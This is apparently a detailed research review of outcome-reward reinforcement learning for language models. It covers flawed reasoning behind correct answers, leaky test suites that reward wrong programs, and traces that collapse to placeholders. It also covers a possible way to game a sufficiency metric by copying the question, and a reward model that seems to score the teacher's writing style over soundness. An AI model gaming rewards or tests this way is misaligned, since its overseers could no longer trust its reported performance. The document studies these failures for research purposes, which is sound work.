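They also repeated the training and tracked the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning. This share rose from the first steps, both on questions the base model could sometimes solve and on harder ones, but more slowly than accuracy. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning. By then GRPO could do little to correct them, because when every rollout in a group is correct, each gets an advantage of zero.

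An 8-billion-parameter model judged all these traces, reading each one three times. Repetition protects against random errors but not against a mistake the judge makes every time. Wen and colleagues checked some difficult cases by hand, but they did not measure the judge's error rates or train a control model on uninformative rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that certain models improve at mathematics even when the reward has no correlation, or a negative one, with the correct answer. Some of the improvement from outcome training may therefore have little to do with the information in the reward.

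In an earlier test, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (DeepMind, 2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. One version learned only from final answers. It generated 96 solutions per problem and trained on those with the right answer. Another learned to imitate solutions written by people. For each version, human raters looked for major mistakes in 200 solutions with correct answers.

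| Training | How one of 96 samples was chosen | Wrong final answers | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
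| Human solutions, then final answers | Reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of supervision gave nearly the same accuracy but very different shares of flawed reasoning. In one example of flawed reasoning, the model had to work out how many face masks someone uses every two days. It found 6 per day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied to get the correct answer, 12.

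These figures support a narrower conclusion than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives 12.4% as the lowest flawed share for any model trained directly on final answers, but the paper's own results include 12.1% and 3.7% for the version that had first learned from human solutions. Adding final-answer training to that version changed the flawed share by less than a percentage point, which was not significant. The raters also disagreed a lot. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% if one rater is enough. The experiment shows that imitating good solutions produced fewer flaws, but it cannot show that outcome training made the model's reasoning worse, because nobody rated that reasoning before training.

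The reward model in the table learned only from final-answer labels. Its judgments of individual steps still matched human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for its own training labels. The researchers suspect that recognizing a valid step was easier for the model than computing the answer. Using the model as the reward in reinforcement learning, instead of checking the answer directly, cut the flawed share from 12.4% to 5.5% in the version that had no human solutions to imitate. They warn that this may depend on using math problems in which wrong steps rarely lead to the right answer, which is less true of harder problems.

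Programming allows a cleaner experiment, because a larger set of tests can expose a wrong program that passed a smaller set. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compares two training runs that differed only in their tests. Both trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on the same 250 short problems. One run rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per problem. The other used about a hundred additional tests per problem instead. Zhang specified the main analysis before collecting the data and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

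In the run with few tests, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed additional tests, and this share stayed flat over 400 steps. An audit found that 48% of the programs that failed were wrong, while the rest failed for other reasons, including defects in the additional tests. In about 12% of groups with a passing program, every program that passed the original tests failed the additional ones, so those programs received all the reinforcement.

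The model mostly did not learn its wrong programs in training. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the same wrong output was at least as common among untrained models' faulty programs that passed the original tests as among the trained model's. This resembles the earlier example in which training raises all correct answers equally and the lucky share stays the same. Training on the weak tests also did little measurable harm to ability. On new problems, the run with more tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75.

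A longer experiment of 800 steps with two other small models also found no growth in faulty rewards, although it could easily have missed a rise of about four points in one of the models. Larger models and harder tasks might behave differently. Zhang could predict the problem before training, which may be the most useful result for a developer. Sixteen samples per task from the untrained model were enough to flag the vulnerable tasks. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged tasks failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

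### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A sound trace can still have no effect on the answer. Yu and colleagues therefore tracked their two metrics during training. With $p_k$ for the probability of the eventual answer when the trace is cut off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, the first metric, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), is

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T),$$

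where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the eventual answer or any other. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, CIR is about 0.27 in bits.

The second metric is Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). A program deletes the answer from the trace, and another model then answers twice, once using the trace and the question and once using the trace alone. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. On the marble question, a trace that said only "write the probability as a fraction and simplify" would score 0, because the numbers are only in the question.

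Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle, one at a time. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18, so the model's answer was practically fixed before it wrote the trace. Some traces shrank to vague plans. On one logic puzzle, a Llama model of similar size eventually wrote only "reasoning process here" as its trace, copying the placeholder from its instructions.

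These models could often solve the puzzles without a reasoning trace. When Yu and colleagues trained the Qwen model to answer directly, it did about as well as the version trained with reasoning on puzzles where both metrics had ended below 0.15. On the others, the version trained with reasoning scored an average of 18 points higher. Low scores on these metrics can therefore mean that the model can solve the task without written reasoning, in which case an outcome reward doesn't favour a useful trace over an empty one.

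The metrics rose reliably on puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The threshold is not sharp, since they also rose on the hardest level of the MATH problems, where accuracy improved by 45 points, from 11% to 56%. On those problems, CIR went from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

Fine-tuning on a small number of teacher traces before reinforcement learning repaired much of the damage. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight puzzles with scores near zero, using traces from OpenAI's o3-mini without the final answers. Without the fine-tuning, the model finished with a CIR of about 0.05, an SR below 0.1 and an accuracy of about 30%. With 64 traces, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65. Accuracy rose to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of traces. Even two or eight traces helped. *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* also fine-tunes the student on teacher responses,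 so if its student reasons better, the cause may be the fine-tuning rather than the ranking.

Their other remedy needs no teacher. It adds CIR or SR to the outcome reward:

$$r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\text{SR},$$

where $\alpha$ is now a weight. Rewarding either property generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could cheat on SR by copying the question into its trace, but the gains remained when Yu and colleagues removed paraphrases of the question before scoring. Neither addition rewards validity, though. With $\alpha=1$, the weight they preferred, a clear trace with a wrong answer can earn as much as a vague trace with a correct one.

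In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined 13 checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that rewarded OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, for correct answers. They planted arithmetic errors in the model's solutions to grade-school problems and trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, to detect the errors. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a solution with an error above one without, so 0.5 is guessing. For one type of error, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a spread within the margin of error, while the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Scores for two other error types were similarly stable.

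At the final answer, a probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93, but at the reasoning steps it did little better than chance. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not how it represents errors. However, a model could make fewer errors while representing them in the same way, and the probes don't measure how often its reasoning is sound. The first checkpoint also came after 200 training steps, so the comparison can't show any earlier change.

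### What explains the differences

Some of the disagreement arises because tasks differ in how much they require written reasoning. Few models of this size can guess the answer to an AIME problem, so good reasoning considerably raises the chance of reward, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model can learn to rotate a small matrix without writing out any steps. The size of the accuracy gain may also matter. The clearest improvements in reasoning came with large gains in accuracy, while the coding model and OLMo-2-1B gained only about three points, which left little room for their reasoning to change.

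It is still unclear whether outcome training lowers the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues saw this share fall slowly, but *FAPO* reports that it stayed near 30% throughout training. One possible reason for the flat share is a changing mix of questions. Suppose the flawed share falls from 30% to 20% on easy questions and from 50% to 40% on hard ones, while answers to hard questions grow from 10% to 50% of all correct answers. The overall share then only falls from 32% to 30%, even though reasoning has improved on both kinds of question.

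The judge could also make reasoning seem to improve when it hasn't. Training may make solutions tidier without making them more valid, and a judge may miss more flaws in tidy solutions. For example, 40% of correct answers might have flawed reasoning at every stage of training, and the judge might wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. If the judge went from catching 90% of the flawed answers to catching 70%, the share of correct answers it flags would fall from 42% to 34%. To rule this out, experts would need to read correct answers to the same questions from early and late in one training run.

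## Building the ranking: teacher answers, correct student answers, wrong student answers

Zhang and colleagues built their three-level ranking from a list of questions, a teacher model and a student model. Their teachers were the open models Llama3-70B and Llama3-8B, and their students were Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They ran the procedure separately on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and on MMLU-Pro.

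### From questions to three kinds of answer

Several steps depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model samples each word. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable next word.

1. Ask the teacher each question five times at each of the temperatures 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.
2. If more than 70% of these 20 responses give the same final answer, use it as the pseudo-label. Otherwise, set the question aside.
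3. Ask the teacher five more times at each temperature from 0.4 to 1.0, in steps of 0.1, to collect more varied solutions. Mark a response as correct if its final answer matches the pseudo-label.
4. Fine-tune the student on the matching teacher responses.
5. Ask the fine-tuned student each question 30 times at temperature 0.7 and mark its answers in the same way.
6. Keep the questions that the student got wrong at least once. For each, draw equal numbers of correct teacher answers, correct student answers and wrong student answers.
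7. Train a reward model on these answers. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned student.
8. Train the student by reinforcement learning on a reward based on the reward model's scores.

The paper is inconsistent on two details. One passage leaves out temperature 0.3, and the main text lists two passes through the fine-tuning data while the appendix lists four. The number of passes matters less than it otherwise would, because Zhang and colleagues kept the saved version of the student that did best on validation questions.

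The vote in step 2 measures how consistent the teacher's answers are, not whether they are right. The five responses at temperature 0 are nearly identical, so a quarter of the votes come from a single solution. That solution's answer passes the threshold if 10 of the other 15 responses agree with it, and those responses usually use similar reasoning because their temperatures are also low.

A confident mistake by the teacher reverses the ranking. Suppose the teacher divides the 16 red marbles by the 48 others in most of its responses, so the pseudo-label becomes 1/3. A student's correct answer of 1/4 is then marked wrong, and the reward model learns to score it below a student's 1/3. Such mistakes were rare with the 70B teacher on GSM8K. On MMLU-Pro, the 8B teacher had no reliable pseudo-label for nearly half of the questions, and the labels it did produce were less accurate.

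Step 6 removes only very easy questions. A student that is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of making at least one mistake in 30 attempts, and a student that is right 99% of the time still has a 26% chance. Very hard questions can also drop out, because the middle level of the ranking requires a correct student answer. A student that is right 2% of the time has only a 45% chance of producing one in 30 attempts. The filter therefore shifts the training data away from the easiest questions, where lucky answers are least common.

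Most of the reward model's data come from the student by design. Zhang and colleagues considered training the reward model only to tell correct teacher answers from wrong ones, but student responses look different from the teacher's, and a model trained on one kind of text can misjudge another.

### What the top comparison rests on

Ranking teacher answers above correct student answers assumes that the teacher reasons better than the student, and nobody checks this for the pairs in the data. How much the reward model can learn about soundness from this comparison depends on how often one trace in a pair is sound and the other is flawed. Let $f_T$ and $f_S$ be the shares of correct teacher and student answers with flawed reasoning, and assume that flaws occur independently. The ranking then places a sound trace above a flawed one in $(1-f_T)f_S$ of the pairs and a flawed trace above a sound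 one in $f_T(1-f_S)$. In the remaining pairs, both traces are sound or both are flawed.

| | Easy problems: $f_T=3\%$, $f_S=10\%$ | Hard problems: $f_T=30\%$, $f_S=50\%$ |
|---|---|---|
| Label favors the sound trace | 9.7% | 35% |
| Label favors the flawed trace | 2.7% | 15% |
| No difference in soundness | 87.6% | 50% |

On easy problems, a difference in soundness can't explain the label on nearly nine pairs in ten. Training still lowers the reward model's loss on these pairs, which pushes it to use anything else that distinguishes the teacher's text. That could be concision, which a developer might be happy to reward, but a short solution isn't necessarily valid. Hard problems provide more pairs that differ in soundness, but a larger share of those pairs have the wrong label. GSM8K is probably closer to the easy case, since Zheng and colleagues found flaws in only 3.5% of correct answers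 there, although the small students in this method may well produce more flawed ones.

Some direct evidence also weighs against trusting teachers too readily. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared the probabilities that teachers assign to correct and wrong traces for the same question. On some tasks, the teachers gave the wrong trace the higher probability more than half of the time, and doubling the teacher's size helped by only a few percentage points. These results cover how teachers rate traces, and the traces they write may be better, especially after filtering by final answer. But the results suggest that size alone doesn't make a teacher a reliable guide to reasoning.

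### The loss, worked through

Let $r_T$ be the reward model's score for a correct teacher answer, $r_S$ for a correct student answer and $r_W$ for a wrong student answer. The loss adds two Bradley-Terry terms and a classification term:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_T-r_S)-\log\sigma(r_S-r_W)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}},\qquad \lambda=0.5.$$

The classification term treats $\sigma(r)$ as the probability that an answer is correct. It averages $-\log\sigma(r)$ over the correct answers and $-\log(1-\sigma(r))$ over the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and found that 0.5 made learning more stable.

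Suppose the teacher's answer scores $r_T=2.0$, the correct student answer $r_S=0.5$ and the wrong student answer $r_W=-1.0$. The gaps between adjacent scores are both 1.5, so each Bradley-Terry term is $-\log\sigma(1.5)=0.201$ and the preference part of the loss is 0.403. The classification losses, in the same order, are 0.127, 0.474 and 0.313, and their mean is 0.305. The total loss is $0.403+0.5\times 0.305=0.555$.

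The derivatives of the loss show how training would change these scores. A positive number in the table means that a training step raises the score.

| Answer | Score | Push from the pairs | Push from classification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, teacher | 2.0 | +0.182 | +0.020 | +0.202 |
| Correct, student | 0.5 | +0.182 − 0.182 = 0 | +0.063 | +0.063 |
| Wrong, student | −1.0 | −0.182 | −0.045 | −0.227 |

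The correct student answer is the better answer in one pair and the worse answer in the other. At its score of 0.5, the two pairs push it equally hard in opposite directions, so only classification moves it. If its score were 1.5, the pairs would push it down by 0.302 and classification would push it up by only 0.030. With the teacher's answer held at 2.0 and the wrong student answer at −1.0, it would settle at about 0.69. The comparison with the teacher's answer thus keeps the student's correct answers well below the teacher's, whether or not the student's reasoning is sound.

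The two comparisons also have equal weight, so the loss treats beating a correct student answer as no less important than beating a wrong one. A developer who cares more about correctness could change this. Lambert describes a margin that the developers of Llama 2 subtracted inside the Bradley-Terry loss when one response was much better than the other:

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}}-m).$$

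With a margin of $m=1$ in the lower comparison only, the upward push on the correct student answer grows from 0.182 to 0.378, while the downward push stays at 0.182. But the margin is not a standard fix; the Llama 3 team dropped it after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

Classification alone would give what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which learns only whether an answer is correct. In this method, classification also rewards the model for recognizing the teacher, even without the teacher-above-student comparison, because all teacher answers in the data are correct while half of the student's are wrong. A reward model that could recognize only the teacher's style would lower its classification loss by giving teacher-like text a high score and student-like text a score of 0. Adding enough wrong teacher answers to make half of the teacher's answers wrong too would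 remove this incentive.

### Where zero lies

If all three scores fall by 3, to −1.0, −2.5 and −4.0, the differences between them don't change, so the preference part stays at 0.403. The mean classification loss rises from 0.305 to 1.303, because the model now gives both correct answers a probability below one half, and the total loss nearly doubles to 1.054. The classification part therefore makes zero the score at which the model gives an answer equal probabilities of being correct and wrong.

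Training pairs never contain answers to different questions, so they also leave all of a question's scores free to shift by a constant. In theory, a reward model could score all answers to one question above zero and all answers to another below zero without increasing its preference loss. Pair accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, would not reveal this. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained reward models on human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4, with and without a term that ties each question's mean score to its mean rating. They then used the scores to select the best 30% of responses across many questions. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the term was slightly more accurate at ordering answers to the same question (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected had a mean rating 0.118 points lower. The experiment involved data selection for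 chat models, not reinforcement learning on mathematics, but a fixed threshold at zero also requires scores that are comparable across questions.

Another way to fix the zero point suits the three-level ranking less well. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a reward model for mathematics with a penalty on each pair,

$$\lambda\,(r_{\text{better}}+r_{\text{worse}})^2,$$

which centers the two scores on zero. That works when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. In the three-level ranking, the correct student answer is the worse one in the top pair and the better one in the bottom pair. With scores $m+d$, $m$ and $m-d$, the two penalties add up to $\lambda(8m^2+2d^2)$, which is smallest at $m=0$ for any gap $d$. The penalty would therefore pull the correct student answer to zero, the boundary between correct and wrong.

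### The reward in reinforcement learning

In the final stage, the student answers questions and PPO updates it with a reward that combines the reward model's score $r$ with two checks. A response without an extractable final answer gets −5. If the answer matches the pseudo-label, the reward is $r$. If it doesn't, the reward is $\min(r,0)$, so a wrong answer never gets a positive reward.

| Rollout | Score $r$ | Reward |
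|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | 1.2 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| No extractable answer | any | −5 |

The wrong answer with a score of 1.2 gets a reward of 0, while the correct answer with a score of −0.4 keeps −0.4 as its reward, so the wrong answer gets the higher reward. If PPO's estimate of the expected reward were −0.225, the average of the first four rows, the wrong answer would have an advantage of +0.225 and the correct one an advantage of −0.175. Training would then make the wrong answer more likely and the correct answer less likely.

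When the reward model scores a wrong answer above a correct one, the cap fixes the order only if the correct answer's score is positive. For example, if the correct answer scores 0.3 and the wrong one 1.2, the cap lowers the wrong answer's reward to 0, below the correct answer's 0.3. If the correct answer's score is negative, the order stays wrong. Such mistakes were common, since the paper's reward models scored a correct student answer above a wrong one in only 66% to 76% of cases.

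Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting 1 from the score of a wrong answer instead of capping it. The wrong answer with a score of 1.2 would then get 0.2, which is still more than the correct answer's −0.4. A developer who wants every correct answer to get a higher reward than every wrong one could use $\sigma(r)$ as the reward for correct answers and a fixed −1 for wrong ones. The correct answer with a score of −0.4 would get 0.40, and correct answers with different scores would still get different rewards.

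The zero point also matters at this stage because the −5 for a missing answer and the cap at 0 don't move with the scores. If every score for a question were 3 points too low, the cap would hardly ever apply, and the −5 would penalize a missing answer less relative to the others. Without these fixed values, adding a constant to all rewards for a question would change little once PPO's estimate of the expected reward had adapted, because PPO subtracts that estimate from the reward.

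The training questions include those used for the reward model and those for which the teacher had no reliable pseudo-label. On the second set, the student's reward for any extractable answer is $r$, without a cap. The reward model was not trained on any answers to these questions, and they are presumably harder than the ones it was trained on. Its score is therefore least reliable on the questions where there is no other check on the student's answer.

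### How the top level could change the student

In this final stage, the reward model scores only the student's rollouts, so learning to rank teacher answers above student answers has no direct use. It can affect the student only if the reward model rates some of the student's rollouts as more teacher-like than others.

Suppose the reward model has learned to distinguish correct answers only by style, giving 2.0 to those in the teacher's style and 0.5 to those in the student's. Every correct rollout is in the student's style, so it gets 0.5 whether it simplifies 16/64 by dividing the numerator and denominator by 16 or by crossing out the 6s. Putting teacher answers at the top of the ranking then gives sound rollouts no advantage over lucky ones.

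Suppose instead that the reward model has learned to reward habits that vary from one student rollout to the next, such as writing out each intermediate quantity. It might give 0.9 to the rollout that divides by 16 and 0.1 to the one that crosses out digits, and training would then favor the valid method. But it could just as readily learn to reward short sentences or a certain layout if those distinguished the teacher's answers. Fine-tuning the student on teacher responses before the reward model scores its answers makes its style more like the teacher's, which should weaken the most obvious cues but probably not all of them.

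The reward model also stays fixed while the student changes. It learned from answers the student gave after fine-tuning, and the student's rollouts become less like those answers as reinforcement learning proceeds. A penalty on large changes to the student limits this drift, and Zhang and colleagues stopped training when validation accuracy no longer improved.

### Accuracy with two teachers and two students

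The paper compares the full method with three alternatives. The simplest is fine-tuning on the teacher's responses. The second, filtered fine-tuning, uses only the responses that match the pseudo-label and is the full method without reinforcement learning. The third uses reinforcement learning with a reward model, without fine-tuning first. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Teacher, student | Teacher's own accuracy | Fine-tuning | Filtered fine-tuning | No fine-tuning | Full method |
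|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70B, 1B | 93.18 | 61.03 | 61.41 | 61.25 | 64.06 |
| GSM8K | 70B, 3B | 93.18 | 80.74 | 80.89 | 80.29 | 82.64 |
| GSM8K | 8B, 1B | 80.97 | 62.85 | 63.08 | 60.12 | 66.03 |
| GSM8K | 8B, 3B | 80.97 | 79.75 | 79.91 | 80.36 | 83.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | 70B, 1B | 56.85 | 31.00 | 32.83 | 26.16 | 35.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 70B, 3B | 56.85 | 41.54 | 42.10 | 35.30 | 44.50 |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B, 1B | 39.88 | 22.62 | 23.85 | 26.44 | 32.00 |
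| MMLU-Pro | 8B, 3B | 39.88 | 31.78 | 34.50 | 36.08 | 40.02 |
| GSM-Plus | 70B, 1B | 83.24 | 39.95 | 40.38 | 42.86 | 41.86 |
| GSM-Plus | 70B, 3B | 83.24 | 61.76 | 62.24 | 63.76 | 63.05 |
| GSM-Plus | 8B, 1B | 68.19 | 42.23 | 43.14 | 40.95 | 43.00 |
| GSM-Plus | 8B, 3B | 68.19 | 62.85 | 62.86 | 64.19 | 64.24 |

The full method came first in all eight comparisons on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, which is more convincing than any one of the smaller gains. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the rise from 61.03% to 64.06% for the 1B student with the 70B teacher means 40 more correct answers. If the two models' results were independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 3.7 points. The true margin is smaller because both models answered the same questions. The paper doesn't report repeated training runs, so the variation between random seeds is unknown.

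The largest gains were on MMLU-Pro with the weaker teacher. The 3B student scored 40.02%, up from 31.78% with fine-tuning and slightly above its teacher's 39.88%. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) contains 12,032 questions, and Zhang and colleagues used 15% of them for testing. The student therefore answered about 149 more questions correctly than with fine-tuning, far more than chance would explain, but only two or three more than its teacher. On GSM8K, the same student beat the 8B teacher by about 27 questions. Both leads over the teacher are within the margin of error for independent results.

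Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gains were largest here because the student had learned least from fine-tuning and had more room to improve. Some of the gain over filtered fine-tuning may also come from practice on more questions. With the 8B teacher, nearly half of the MMLU-Pro questions had no pseudo-label, so filtered fine-tuning never used them, while reinforcement learning did.

A student that scores higher on MMLU-Pro doesn't necessarily reason better. If each question has ten options and unsound reasoning has a 10% chance of reaching the correct one, the guessing formula implies that a student with 31.78% accuracy reasons soundly on 24% of questions. The rise to 40.02% could equally mean that this share grew to 33%, or that it stayed at 24% while the student got better at eliminating options, so that unsound reasoning reached the correct answer 21% of the time instead of 10%.

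### Altered questions

GSM-Plus is the paper's only test on a different kind of question from those used in training. *GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) alters each GSM8K test question in eight ways, such as changing the numbers, adding an operation or inserting an irrelevant fact. Zhang and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on these altered questions without further training. A student that learned sounder methods should do better on them than one that learned patterns specific to GSM8K.

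In three of the four teacher-student pairings on GSM-Plus, a reduced version beat the full method. With the 70B teacher, skipping fine-tuning raised the score from 41.86% to 42.86% for the 1B student and from 63.05% to 63.76% for the 3B student. With the 8B teacher and the 1B student, filtered fine-tuning scored 0.14 points higher than the full method. These differences are small, but they contradict the paper's statement that the full method consistently outperforms the others.

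The average advantage over plain fine-tuning across the four pairings also shrank, from 2.8 points on GSM8K to 1.3 on GSM-Plus. Li and colleagues measure robustness by the performance drop rate, the share of its original accuracy that a model loses on the altered questions. The figures from Zhang and colleagues give the following drop rates.

| Teacher, student | Fine-tuning | No fine-tuning | Full method |
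|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, 1B | 34.5% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| 70B, 3B | 23.5% | 20.6% | 23.7% |
| 8B, 1B | 32.8% | 31.9% | 34.9% |
| 8B, 3B | 21.2% | 20.1% | 22.6% |

The full method lost at least as large a share of its accuracy as fine-tuning in every pairing, and the version that skipped fine-tuning always lost the least. This is weak evidence against the idea that the ranking made the students' reasoning sounder. The differences are small, and one of the eight alterations deletes a fact that the question needs. The right response is then to say that the fact is missing, but a reward of −5 for a missing answer may discourage this. The version without fine-tuning had the same penalty, though, so the penalty can't fully explain the pattern.

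### What the ablations leave open

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to measure its contribution. The paper's most relevant ablation compares sources of data for the reward model, using the 70B teacher and the 1B student on GSM8K.

| Training after the teacher's responses are filtered | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 1,319 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 61.41% | 810 |
| Fine-tuning, then a reward model trained only on teacher answers | 62.85% | 829 |
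| Full method | 64.06% | 845 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the last gain, from 829 to 845 correct answers, to the student's answers, which better match what the reward model sees in reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but the loss also changed. The reward model trained only on teacher answers used classification alone, while the full method added both Bradley-Terry terms. The 16 extra correct answers could come from the student data, the comparison between correct and wrong student answers, the comparison between teacher and correct student answers, or chance.

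Another ablation varied the ratio of teacher to student answers in the reward model's training data. The ratio had little effect on how well the reward model distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, but a large effect on how well it distinguished correct teacher answers from correct student answers. The two comparisons therefore seem to rely at least partly on different features of the text.

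Zhang and colleagues did not test removing only the teacher-above-student term, or using the pseudo-label alone as the reward, with 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Without these comparisons, we can't credit the gains to the top level of the ranking, or even to having a reward model. The comparisons would take four runs from the same fine-tuned student, each with several seeds. The team has not revised the paper since posting it in February 2025.

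| Run | Reward | What it adds to the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 if the answer matches the pseudo-label, otherwise 0 | |
| B | Reward model trained on student answers only | A learned score |
| C | As B, with teacher answers in the classification term | A link between the teacher's style and correctness |
| D | As C, with the teacher-above-student comparison | The top level |

Runs B to D should use the same reward rule, and all four runs should leave out questions without a pseudo-label, because run A has no reward for them. The difference between C and D would then measure what the top level contributes to accuracy. Measuring its contribution to soundness would also require grading the traces behind the correct answers in each run. Zhang and colleagues did not do this for their students and report only the accuracy of the final answers.

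## Checking whether the reward model learned soundness or authorship

In every pair at the top of the ranking, the teacher wrote the better answer and the student wrote the worse one. A reward model could fit these pairs by recognizing the teacher's writing style, without checking the reasoning. High accuracy on them is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to score reasoning.

### How far soundness alone could go

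Suppose 30% of correct student answers and 10% of correct teacher answers have flawed reasoning, and the flaws occur independently.

| Teacher's answer | Student's answer | Share of pairs | Choice based on soundness alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Flawed | 27% | Agrees with the label |
| Sound | Sound | 63% | Coin toss |
| Flawed | Flawed | 3% | Coin toss |
| Flawed | Sound | 7% | Contradicts the label |

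A scorer that responded only to soundness would get the 27% right, the 7% wrong and half of the remaining 66% right by chance. It would agree with 60% of the labels. With $f_S$ and $f_T$ again standing for the student's and the teacher's flawed shares, its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{f_S-f_T}{2}.$$

This holds even if the flaws are not independent, because only the difference between the two shares matters.

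Zhang and colleagues report how often their reward models ordered each kind of pair as labeled. The last column uses the formula in reverse to give the difference between the student's and the teacher's flawed shares needed for soundness alone to explain the result.

| Test | Teacher, student | Correct above wrong student answer | Teacher above correct student answer | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
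| GSM8K | 70B, 1B | 70.4% | 72.2% | 44 points |
| GSM8K | 70B, 3B | 70.8% | 70.3% | 41 points |
| GSM8K | 8B, 1B | 65.7% | 88.3% | 77 points |
| GSM8K | 8B, 3B | 68.2% | 93.8% | 88 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 70B, 1B | 66.4% | 77.5% | 55 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 70B, 3B | 66.7% | 90.3% | 81 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B, 1B | 74.2% | 85.1% | 70 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B, 3B | 76.1% | 88.0% | 76 points |

For soundness to explain the 93.8%, at least 88% of the student's correct answers to grade-school problems would have to rest on flawed reasoning, even if the teacher's never did. On MMLU-Pro, applying the guessing formula to the models' accuracy gives rates of flawed reasoning that differ by only 4 to 19 points, so a scorer based only on soundness would be 52% to 59% accurate. In seven of the eight rows, the reward model was also better at telling the teacher from the student than at telling correct answers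 from wrong ones.

The GSM8K results for the two teachers are also hard to explain by differences in soundness. The 8B teacher's accuracy was 81.0%, and the 3B student's was 79.9% after fine-tuning on filtered answers, yet the reward model distinguished their correct answers 94% of the time. The 70B teacher and the 1B student were much further apart in accuracy, at 93.2% and 61.4%, but the reward model distinguished their correct answers only 72% of the time. If it measured the quality of reasoning, the second pair should have been easier to distinguish. The paper's footnotes link the 8B teacher to a base model and the 70B teacher to an instruction-tuned one. If the links are right, the two teachers' texts may differ for reasons unrelated to soundness.

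All of this is an inference from accuracy figures. Zhang and colleagues did not test which features their reward models used.

### Quality comes in degrees

The calculation treats every solution as either sound or flawed, but one sound solution can still be better than another, for instance because it is clearer or skips fewer steps. A reward model that responds to such differences could exceed 60% without learning to identify authors.

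The student had also learned from the teacher's responses before the reward model received its answers, which should have made those answers harder to tell from the teacher's. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) found such an effect in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. When they trained a classifier to identify which of two models had written a text, accuracy was 96.5% before both models were fine-tuned on the same ChatGPT dialogues and 59.8% afterwards. However, that experiment compared two students with each other, not a student with its teacher.

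The differences in quality would have to be very large to produce an accuracy of 93.8%. If the quality of correct answers follows a bell curve of the same width for both models, the teacher's average would be 2.2 standard deviations above the student's, which is hard to believe when the teacher's accuracy is only one point higher.

Differences in authorship alone could produce figures of this size. Sun and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and their classifier identified the author of a single text in 63% to 86% of cases, depending on the pair of models. Sorting two texts by author is easier, and under the same bell-curve assumption those figures correspond to about 68% to 93% on pairs, close to the range that Zhang and colleagues report. The texts were chat responses, so the match is only suggestive.

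Concise, clear writing may be worth rewarding for its own sake, but rewarding concision can favor the unsound solution. On the marble question, crossing out the 6s takes fewer words than dividing both numbers by 16.

### What other reward models respond to

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) warns about the same problem in benchmarks. To save money, developers often take the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well by recognizing the strong model's style. RM-Bench instead uses the same model for both responses wherever possible and produces each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In its hard comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, chose correctly in 46.6% of them, worse than chance.

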